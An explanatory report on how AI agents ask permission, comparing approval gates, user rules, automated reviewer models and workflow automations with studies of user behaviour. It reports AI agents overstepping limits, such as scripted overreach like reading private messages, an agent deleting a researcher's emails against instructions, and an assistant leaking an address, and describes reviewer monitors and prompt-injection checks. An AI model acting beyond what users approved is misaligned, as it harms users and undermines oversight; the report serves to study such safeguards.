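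In the older side panel, Claude also asked for a single approval before starting a task. It proposed a plan that named the websites it would use. After the user approved the plan, Claude could work within it, though it still asked before sensitive steps. The newer panel has no such plan and starts in Auto mode.

Payments have the strictest approval requirements. The user must review the details of each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, then approve it with her face or fingerprint. OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes, says Wallet pays with a substitute credential, so neither the assistant nor the shop sees the real card number. Some websites may refuse purchases by agents even after the user approves them, and OpenAI tells users to look for the shop's confirmation.

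When ChatGPT is used to trade financial assets, OpenAI requires a separate confirmation of every transaction outside ChatGPT, in a process that the financial provider controls. Few other services that people connect seem to have a comparable check. Gmail, for example, doesn't require the account owner to confirm emails that an assistant sends.

Requiring approval for payments does not prevent other kinds of harm. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 *Guardian* report that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and a buyer turned up at his house.

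### Twenty-one proposals for user permissions

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems that would let users set their own limits on an agent. They started with 30 candidates and dropped those that fixed one policy for all users, dealt only with language models that don't call tools, or described no concrete system. Eight of the 21 came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve came from preprints, and one was an open-source program without a paper.

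The work of an approval system can be divided into three steps. If a florist wanted her assistant to email only existing customers, she would first specify that rule, perhaps in a sentence or by ticking boxes. The system would then derive a rule that a computer can apply, which means settling who counts as a customer. Finally, it would enforce the rule by checking each email before it goes out. A mistake at any step could let the wrong message through.

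The proposals pursue three main aims, and none achieves all of them:

- Twelve try to reduce the user's effort. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five ask for no rules at all and predict them from the user's request or other context.
- Eleven express the rules in a formal language, so that their meaning is exact. MiniScope, with its solver for the smallest set of permissions, is one of these.
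- Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, through fixed code or the user's own decision, so that no language model judges whether an action complies.

Of the low-effort systems, five enforce their rules deterministically and two use formal rules, but none does both. These overlaps don't quite show that a system could combine all three properties, though the researchers argue that they do. A rule like "Only email existing customers" is easy to write because it leaves out much of the detail a computer needs to apply it exactly. Supplying that detail takes the user more effort, and if a model supplies it instead, fixed code may end up enforcing the wrong rule.

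Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial products generally did better. In Claude Cowork, however, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without access to the folder, but when they reopened an old session, it still had access.

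The main criticism of the commercial agents is that users had to choose between approving action after action and handing the decision to a model they could barely control. Codex presented this choice most clearly, with automatic review off by default and a visible switch, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. Claude's newer settings let users combine the two approaches. A user can let Auto mode handle routine calendar changes and set the tool that sends email to "Always ask", but she has to know that "Needs approval" does not have the same effect.

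## How people respond to permission requests, and what the alternatives achieve

An approval gate helps the florist only if she refuses the actions she doesn't want. She has no security training, she is usually busy with something else, and the card she sees describes one step of a longer task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) put 113 people without software backgrounds in roughly her position and compared three ways of giving them control.

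### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan recruited adults in the United States through a paid testing service and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through one day of tasks, from the morning's email and calendar to an airport trip and the evening's travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as replying to a dinner host and booking a $35 ride to the airport.

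The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to phone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions, and read the user's private messages.

Each participant used one of three permission systems:

- Per-action approval: the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
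- Model review: a language model had judged every action before the study. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules: before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions that fitted none of these categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran automatically.

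| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People's own standing rules protected them least. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that these rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap with per-action approval remained statistically reliable. That gap is about 1.4 extra overreach actions per person in one day.

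The rules didn't clearly save time either. They removed about seven requests per person, but participants first had to set the rules. The adjusted saving over per-action approval was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once.

### Why "ask" protected so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all their rules. Participants were therefore asked during the day about most of the decisions they could have settled in advance.

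Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain why people with standing rules approved overreach more often. They answered fewer requests than the per-action group, yet they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40%. Part of that gap may exist because cautious people who had chosen "never" for private data didn't see those requests, which left more permissive people to answer them. But even counting automatic blocks, 60% of overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

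Yan's data can't show what made the difference. One guess is that people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Another is that judging every action, including the trivial ones, kept the per-action group thinking about whether each one belonged to the task.

Private information is the most striking case. None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read bank records or private messages, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with them. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked those 23 whether it could read their private messages, 17 said yes. In defense of those who chose "ask", they did not know what the tasks would be when they set their rules, and in the other categories "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

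People also contradicted their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" and later received a request for the matching action. They approved 24 of those requests. All three groups still reported a similarly strong sense of control, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how much their settings protect them.

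### How far the experiment reaches

Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, probably a much higher share than a working assistant would produce. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what each participant wanted. At least 84% of people in every group approved the call to the airport when asked, and many may have been glad of it. So approving overreach is not always a mistake, though that is harder to say about letting an assistant read private messages uninvited.

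The recruitment also complicates the comparison, because Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then added participants to the rules group alone to even out the numbers. The original random sample gives a similar result, with standing rules 25.0 points behind per-action approval, but it has only 16 people in the rules group.

Real standing rules would also let through more actions they should block than the ones in the experiment, where Yan had sorted the actions into categories by hand. A working product needs software that recognises which of hundreds of tools can delete something or spend money. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name, description and inputs. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

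### The wish to be asked

People care about being asked first, at least for some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask first. Emailing a professor scored 4.65. The other four tasks (finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking coursework before submission) scored between 2.40 and 2.85.

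The researchers had classed the coursework check as the highest-stakes task, but the agent only gave advice and left the student to submit the file. The agent sent the email to another person without showing the student a preview. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets that the agent acted without permission even though it did the job competently.

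One student told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop for a review. Claude created a draft without asking and explained that the user's request implied permission. That explanation would hardly have satisfied this student.

The email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of it involving a recipient. It also measured what students wanted, not what they would have done with a preview. Yan's participants received the requests they had chosen to receive, and still approved most of the actions that overreached.

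### Approval fatigue

Users who repeatedly see similar requests start to approve them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard it as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

Most of the measurements come from software developers, who may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day and often have to judge code. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how careful people are.

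According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

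About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so the decline, which looks like fatigue, explains only a small part of the failure. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic, which was about to replace most of these requests with automated review, had a commercial interest in the result.

The information on the card also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the tool is permitted, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

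Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. A second group, whose prompt showed the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a sentence stating the combined effect of the agent's steps, approved 24.2%. This group took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate actions (85.8% compared with 91.7%). A plain log of the agent's steps cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from showing the history at all. With 20 people per group, the researchers couldn't establish that the second group's prompt worked better than the log.

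In these studies, people refused between 14% and 76% of bad requests. The higher refusal rates come from tests in which a third to a half of the requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a long session. The florist will also rarely see a bad request, but her cards show actions like "send this email to this customer", which she can judge far better than a shell command. Her refusal rate could well lie between the 14% of Anthropic's testers and the 60% of Yan's per-action group.

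Developers who find the requests unbearable can also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents that destroyed or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could lead to this. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without approving each step. In 31, the prompt lacked the information users needed to judge the action, and a few reports involved both problems. Nobody knows how many developers used automatic approval without trouble, so the counts can't show how much it raises the risk. The practice is common, though. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

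### Predicting the user's answer

An assistant could ask less often if software could predict its user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people about imagined situations in which a personal assistant might share their data, in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They used the answers to build a predictor with two parts. A language model predicts a person's decision in a new case from some of their earlier ones. Collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films, adds information about what people with similar answers decided.

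The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and history from one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. When Wu and colleagues accepted only its confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the system then left some decisions to the user.

At 85.1% accuracy, an assistant that had to decide 20 times a day whether to share something would get about three decisions wrong, some by sharing too much and some by refusing needlessly. The study covered only access to data, so it didn't test whether people's wishes about sending, paying or deleting are as predictable.

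A harder problem is choosing which decisions a predictor should learn from. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A predictor trained on clicks would learn to approve whatever its user approved when tired. Wu and colleagues avoided this by collecting answers to hypothetical questions, but Yan's participants later approved many actions they had ruled out when answering similar questions. The earlier answers seem a better basis for automatic decisions because people gave them when no task was waiting on their approval. Still, people sometimes change their minds for good reasons once they see the details.

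### Conleash and approvals with limits

Choosing "Always allow" for a tool gives the assistant broad permission to use it, while choosing "Allow once" means the user has to answer the same question next time. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a middle option, Conleash. It runs between the assistant and its MCP servers, and reuses an approval only for calls within the limits the user accepted.

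Conleash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. It stores each approval in the same form. A new call can run without another request if a single stored approval is at least as broad as the call on all four properties. Permission to read a folder covers reading a file inside it, but not deleting that file or reading a folder elsewhere. If no approval covers the call, or the closest rules conflict, Conleash asks the user.

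Li and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers a customer's product enquiry. At the start, the user writes a rule: "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". The task then unfolds as follows:

1. The assistant wants to email a brochure. Conleash offers the user several options that limit both which files it may attach and who may receive them.
2. It wants to search for prices. The user allows searches in the sales folder, and later searches there run without another request.
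3. It tries to search the whole home folder. The tool is the same and the assistant is still only reading, but the location is broader than the approval, so Conleash asks again.
4. Suppose the user agrees. The assistant finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive to an outsider. Conleash has kept track of the sensitive data through the compression, and it blocks the email under the user's rule without asking.

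If the user had clicked "Always allow" for both tools, the wider search and the email would have gone through without a prompt. Here, her original rule overrides any later approval, which protects her from hasty clicks. The rule is also more binding than an instruction typed into a chat, which an agent can ignore. A safety researcher found this out when an agent ignored her instructions and deleted emails from her inbox.

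In a benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls, Conleash made the correct decision at 98.2% of steps. It let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded a limit. A language model wrote the sequences, and the correct answers follow Conleash's own definition of a limit, so the scores mostly show that the system works as its designers intended.

A test on real work covered 1,435 calls in 50 sessions from six developers. The researchers labeled 291 of the calls as going beyond what the user had approved. Conleash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's Auto mode caught 6. However, Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and a call can exceed an earlier approval without doing any harm.

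Li and colleagues also asked 16 people, most of them daily users of AI agents, to compare Conleash with ordinary approval buttons. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred Conleash. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the calls, so those calls needed no new request. People seem willing to approve more in advance when the permission is narrow, and that narrowness may be part of what Yan's four broad categories lacked.

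The participants also wrote 48 rules in their own words, and Conleash correctly enforced 45. One that it couldn't interpret was "don't touch my photos", which is worrying because it is just the sort of rule a non-specialist would write. Conleash also can't express time limits, so the ChatGPT user who wanted to approve changes only in selected databases, or only for the next 30 minutes, would get at most the database restriction.

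Conleash also uses a language model, which has to classify each call before the fixed rules apply. In the tests, classification took 4.69 seconds per call, while checking the rules took about 8 milliseconds. If the model misjudges what a call does, Conleash will apply the rules to the wrong description.

### Software that reviews actions

Automated review goes further by replacing the person for most decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in the company's coding agent. The first scans the files and web pages that Claude reads and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection. In the second, a separate model compares consequential actions with the user's request, as in Claude's browser version.

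The reviewing model sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude stops and checks with the user.

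In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted more than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic said at the time that the feature could not replace careful human review where the stakes were high.

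However, few people review carefully. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, automated review blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the software had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

That result concerns commands that nearly any expert would call dangerous. Everyday overreach is harder to judge, because some travellers would welcome $12 of travel insurance and others would not. Even experts disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan had reviewers label 125 actions of the kind that coding agents take, and they agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

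In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but also three actions that the tasks required, including the ride to the airport. Blocking everything it flagged would have prevented all the overreach but left the traveller without a ride. The model asked for permission instead, so the traveller could get the ride, but participants also approved 46% of the overreach.

Hossain and colleagues had some success with software that checks an agent's actions against the user's own restriction and tracks where each file came from. It cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the software needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, completion of legitimate tasks dropped to 77%.

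Anthropic's published measurements for Auto mode concern coding, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the reviewer would recognise an email that a florist wouldn't want to send.

### When a request is worth making

The argument for fewer permission requests is that users have limited attention. Each request about a trivial change makes users a little more likely to approve the next important one without checking it, and if they get too many, they may turn requests off altogether. Microsoft has argued for this reason that agents should ask people only about higher-impact or uncertain actions.

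Yan's results are the best argument for caution about cutting permission requests. The group that answered the most requests blocked the most overreach and spent only 22 seconds more over the whole day than the group with model review. A developer who faces hundreds of requests can't work that way, but someone whose assistant attempts 18 actions a day probably can. So findings about developers are a weak reason to remove approval gates from the florist's mailbox.

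For changes the user can reverse, an undo function may work better than a permission request. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden, harmful side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still in the separate layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

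A similar arrangement would suit a calendar or an order sheet, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read or private data that has left the account. Yan suggests delaying some actions with a short countdown so that the user can cancel them.

Requests seem most useful where an action reaches another person or can't be undone, which is also where the students most wanted them. The florist would see a card for payments, permanent deletions and emails to new addresses, with each email's recipient and full message shown. A limited approval could cover delivery updates to existing customers, and the assistant could make calendar changes without asking, as long as the florist had a way to reverse them. People may also take larger decisions more seriously than small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for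 individual permissions. Some of that difference must arise because plans need more correction, but it also suggests that people who approve permission cards without reading them will still read something that looks worth reading.

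## How workflow builders start an assistant without a person

A permission card works best when the user has just typed a request and is still looking at the screen. On an automation platform, the user may have built the workflow months ago, and a customer's email can start a run at night. Whether anyone approves what the assistant does next depends on how the user set up the workflow, and often on a single step in it.

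### Triggers, nodes and stored credentials

In n8n, an open-source automation platform, a user places boxes called nodes on a canvas and draws lines between them. Each node does one job and passes its result to the next. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, a study of 6,003 public n8n workflows, describe four kinds of node:

- Trigger nodes start a run and supply its first data, such as a new email.
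- App nodes, also called action nodes, read or change something in another service.
- Core nodes do general jobs such as choosing between branches or keeping a schedule.
- AI cluster nodes consist of a main node and smaller ones that extend it, for instance by supplying a language model.

Suppose the florist builds a workflow for her order form. The trigger fires when a customer submits the form. A model step extracts the delivery date from the customer's message, and a logic step checks whether that date is less than three days away. If it is, an action step sends the florist an alert. Otherwise, another action step adds a row to the order sheet.

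Some triggers poll, meaning the platform checks a service for anything new at fixed intervals. Others use a webhook, where the service sends the platform a notice as soon as something happens. With either method, if the trigger is "new email", anyone who knows the florist's email address can start a run.

Every node that reaches an outside account uses a stored credential, which often allows more than the node it was first created for needs. In scrapernode's *Automated email classification & response system with Gmail, GPT, and Sheets*, a page from a site that mirrors n8n templates, sending, labelling and drafting all use the same type of Gmail sign-in. So someone who connected Gmail only to save drafts can probably add a sending step later without seeing another consent screen.

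### A fixed path and an agent step

In a fixed workflow, the user sets the steps in advance and the model carries out one of them, such as choosing one of four categories or writing the text of a reply. It can choose the wrong category or write something foolish, but it can't decide to open the order sheet, because the workflow has no step for that.

n8n's AI Agent node gives the model more freedom. The user attaches a language model and a set of tools to it, and during each run the model picks which tools to call, in what order and how often. Tang and colleagues separate two kinds of line in these diagrams. Ordinary lines show which node runs next, whereas the lines that join an agent to its tools only show what it has available. A user can study the drawing of an agent closely and still not know what it will do with a particular email.

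Replacing one node can turn a fixed workflow into an agent. If the florist has a node in which a model writes replies, she can replace it with an AI Agent node and attach tools for searching her mail, editing the order sheet and sending messages. The trigger and credentials stay the same. When a customer asks to move a delivery, the model can now look up the order, change the date and confirm the change. This improves on the earlier version, which could only write a reply without knowing what the customer had ordered.

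The swap also affects where an approval step has to go. In the fixed workflow, the florist can put one between writing and sending. An agent calls its tools from inside its own node, so a review step after that node comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. n8n's guide to human oversight suggests giving the agent a tool for contacting a person, so that "the agent itself decides when to ask" for clarification. This helps when the model is unsure, but it isn't an approval gate, because the model can still act without asking.

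Even a fixed workflow in which the model decides very little can have standing authority, if its last node sends an email without a person approving it first.

### Changing "create draft" to "send"

n8n's *Gmail email classifier with GPT-4 auto-generated draft replies* is a public template that a company called Supira made for small businesses and freelancers. It works as follows:

1. Every 15 minutes, n8n checks Gmail for new messages.
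2. A model sorts each message into a category such as High Priority, Inquiry or Finance/Billing.
3. A model writes a reply, using a separate prompt for each category. Urgent messages get a short reply with clarifying questions, inquiries get a polite and complete answer, and billing messages get a confirmation of the amount, due date and invoice number.
4. The workflow labels the message and saves the reply as a draft in the same thread.

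scrapernode's copy of the template lists a text classifier and steps that call an OpenAI model, but no AI Agent node, so the path is fixed. Someone who imports it today may well choose a newer model than GPT-4. The replies would improve, and the path would stay the same.

Tang and colleagues found the 15-minute interval in the workflow's JSON file, a text file that records every node and its settings. The workflow diagram doesn't show the interval, so users who rely on the diagram can miss details like this.

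Suppose a bride writes at 11:40 on a Saturday night to ask whether the florist is free on 12 June and still charges what a friend paid last year. The model receives the body of her email but not the florist's calendar or price list. Because its prompt calls for a complete answer, it might confirm both the date and the price. The reply is in the florist's drafts by midnight. On Sunday the florist notices that she already has two weddings that day and corrects the reply before sending it, so nobody else sees the mistake.

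Because the florist sends each email herself, the folder of drafts is an approval gate, even though the template has no step called "approval".

Suppose she changes the last step from "create draft" to "send". The trigger, prompts and model stay the same, and the model writes the same words. Her Gmail credential probably covers sending already, the new step supplies the missing tool, and a person no longer decides whether the email goes out. The workflow therefore meets all three conditions for standing authority over sending.

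The bride now reads the reply before the florist does, perhaps within minutes, and may book her venue based on it. The florist may not see it unless she looks through her sent mail. If the reply is wrong, she can only write again and apologise, whereas she could have deleted a draft.

The same change is even riskier in the billing branch, where the prompt calls for a reply that confirms an amount and an invoice number. The model can take these only from the sender's own email. If the invoice is wrong or fraudulent, a draft reply does no harm, but sending it would signal to the sender that the shop accepts the amount.

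A workflow that sends replies can also cause a loop. An out-of-office answer counts as a new email, so two automated mailboxes could reply to each other every 15 minutes until somebody noticed. A workflow that only saves drafts can't start this kind of loop.

The florist would also lose a good way of checking the model. Tang and colleagues suggest measuring how much people change drafts before sending them. After a month of drafts, she would know roughly how often she had to correct a price or a date. Once the workflow sends its own replies, she has no corrected versions to compare and learns about errors mostly from customers who complain.

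Some replies may still be worth sending automatically. A customer who gets an answer on Saturday night may not write to another florist, and a reply that gives the opening hours needs little review. scrapernode's *Gmail email categorization & auto reply with GPT-4o and Google Sheets* describes a similar template that automates only some replies. It saves drafts for high-priority messages, apparently answers customer inquiries without review, and forwards a summary of each billing message to an accounting address. But a model decides which emails count as inquiries, and that category could cover both a question about opening hours and the bride's question about a date and a price.

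### When nobody answers the request

A workflow can also send email and still have an approval gate. Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook*, a set of teaching examples for n8n, includes one that does. A person submits text through a form and chooses Slack or email for the review. An AI agent improves the text, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons, then pauses. The next step has separate branches for approved, rejected and timed out. If nobody answers within the time limit, the request goes to a manager.

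The florist could add the same step to the Gmail template, between writing the email and sending it. Tapping a button on her phone would be quicker than opening a draft, but a draft is easier to correct. With only two buttons, she would have to reject a whole email because of one wrong date.

The timed-out branch matters most when the workflow runs at night. In Sarvia's example, there is a manager to ask, but the florist has none, so she has to decide what the workflow should do when nobody responds. After a timeout, an approval workflow that a user shared on DEV Community, a site for programmers, posts a Slack message that mentions the manager and includes the words "Auto-approving as this is a low-risk item". If the workflow then does what the message announces, the approval step only delays the action, and the workflow can act without approval whenever the reviewer is busy, which is when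 a small business most needs that step.

The documentation for Conductor OSS, an open-source workflow system for developers, recommends the opposite rule: "Absence of approval is not approval". It treats refusal and expiry as separate outcomes, and neither leads to sending. It also warns that a refusal can reach the next step as the text "false" rather than the logical value false. Many programming languages treat any text that isn't empty as true, so a careless check would treat the refusal as consent. A person who draws workflows without writing code is unlikely to look for this mistake, but could find it by pressing "Reject" once in a test.

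### Zapier Agents

To set up an agent in Zapier Agents, the user describes what she wants in ordinary language, connects her apps and chooses a trigger. The agent then runs in the background. It contacts the user when something is ambiguous or goes wrong, according to AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*, an entry in a survey of 30 agents by researchers affiliated with MIT and Cambridge. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), covering the same survey, reports that incoming emails or database changes often start enterprise agents.

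It is sensible for an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this protects users only if the agent recognises the ambiguity. An agent that wrongly assumes the florist is free on 12 June has no reason to ask. Limiting the actions an agent can take is a firmer safeguard. Zapier says that users choose what an agent can do, "like drafting an email without sending it". Users can therefore choose between drafting and sending here too, through a setting on the agent rather than a step in a workflow diagram.

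Zapier also offers a check for personal data, toxic language and prompt injection in AI-generated text, which can stop a workflow or pass the text to a person. These categories don't cover a polite email with the wrong price. The user can pause an agent and read a log of its activity, which mainly helps after the agent has acted. Zapier reported to the index that its agents had no persistent memory between sessions, so a correction made in one session might not carry over to the next unless the user also changed the agent's instructions or data.

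### ChatGPT tasks that start from an email

ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks work in much the same way, but within a chat product. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user describes an event and what ChatGPT should do about it, then reviews three fields called Trigger, Condition and Prompt. A Gmail task can respond to every new message or only to certain senders or subjects. A Slack task can respond to new messages in a channel where the user has added ChatGPT. The florist's Plus plan allows five active tasks, and her event-triggered tasks together can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day.

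Without a filter in the Condition field, any stranger's email can start an email-triggered task. If the filter limits the task to emails from one ribbon supplier, it starts only on messages that appear to come from that supplier.

OpenAI describes no time limit after which a task waiting for approval proceeds without it, so this is safer than the auto-approving workflow. However, work can stop without the user noticing, and OpenAI advises people whose task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval. A florist who returns on Monday to a weekend of unanswered enquiries may well loosen her permission settings to prevent this, and the task then no longer pauses before the actions she has allowed.

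Connecting an account can create a task that the user never asked for. When someone links a bank account to ChatGPT Finances, OpenAI may add a "Weekly finances update", which the user can pause or delete. The update only produces a summary, so it doesn't authorize ChatGPT to move money, but it starts running on a schedule the user didn't choose.

### Dots look for their own work

With dots, the user doesn't even have to name an event. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. The tools for this unprompted research are read-only, so a dot might notice in the florist's mail that a supplier has raised its prices, but it can't cancel the order as part of that research.

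Other controls determine what a dot does after the search. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user chooses what the dot can do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. The read-only limit thus applies to how a dot finds work, and a user can still give it standing authority over the work it finds. OpenAI's examples leave some doubt about when a dot needs approval. The dot that notices a cheaper television starts the refund request only after approval, but another dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps "rearrange shifts", with no mention of approval.

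A dot's access grows as it works. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, describes setting one up in its first week. It began with access only to its own cloud computer and asked for other tools when a task required them. He found the requests natural and became comfortable allowing more. A request that comes with a task is easier to judge than a long list on a consent screen, since the user can see what the access is for. Access also accumulates one reasonable step at a time, as it did with the florist's four connections.

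### What a copied template leaves out

Many people start from somebody else's workflow. An n8n user can export a workflow as a JSON file, and another user can import it. The file contains the nodes, their connections, the prompts and settings such as a 15-minute trigger interval, so if the original approves actions after a timeout, the copy does too.

An imported template doesn't include credentials. The Gmail template tells users to connect their own Gmail and OpenAI accounts and to replace placeholders with the identifiers of their own Gmail labels. scrapernode's *Smart email manager with Gmail, GPT-4 classification & auto-responses* describes a larger template that is switched off when imported and has seven Gmail steps to configure. Setup gives new users some time to look at what they have imported. But most of it is getting the connections to work, and users can finish without asking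 whether the last step should send email.

The template also leaves out what its author learned from using the workflow. Supira may know which emails the classifier confuses, or may have chosen drafts because early replies contained mistakes. The template's page lists requirements, set-up steps and ideas for customising it, but no known errors. The final set-up step is to run the workflow and check that drafts appear, which shows that the parts work together but gives little evidence that the replies are good. Reading the JSON file wouldn't settle that either because, as Tang and colleagues point out, JSON records a workflow's design and can't fully show how it behaves when it runs.

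ChatGPT's shared tasks separate the same things more explicitly. The link contains the task's title, instructions, schedule and time zone, and sometimes the choice of model. It leaves out the creator's name, earlier results, saved memories, custom instructions and connected accounts. Suppose another florist's custom instructions tell ChatGPT never to quote a price by email. Her shared task may work well for her partly because of that instruction, but someone who copies the task won't get the instruction or know that it mattered.

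The copy also runs under the recipient's own permissions, so it can have more authority than the original. A task that pauses before every email in its author's account could send emails without asking in the account of someone with looser settings. If the author later corrects a fault in the task, OpenAI doesn't update the copies that other people have already made.

Teams can share an agent itself instead of copying it, which can let the people who run it use access that belongs to someone else. In ChatGPT's workspace agents, the author chooses whether each person signs in with their own account or everyone uses a connection that belongs to the agent. OpenAI advises against using a personal account for a shared connection unless the author understands the risks. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need a person's approval by default, but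 the author can alter this. If the owner of a four-person shop connected her own mailbox for everyone to use and turned the approvals off, any employee who could run the agent could have it send email from her address without her seeing it first.

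## How often user-built assistants hold standing authority

The last step of the florist's workflow determines whether it saves drafts or sends emails. Claude may or may not ask before sending, depending on a mode and a tool setting that she may have chosen months apart. To learn how many people's assistants can act without asking them, a researcher would have to check these details in a large number of real accounts. Most of the available studies examine data that is easier to collect, such as public templates, downloads and forum posts.

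### What a count would have to record

The right sample would be non-specialists who have connected an assistant to at least one account. For each connection, the researcher would record which actions the credential allows, which tools are enabled, and which actions need a person's approval. The researcher would count emails to other people, payments, deletions, and changes to records a business relies on, but not drafts or notes to oneself.

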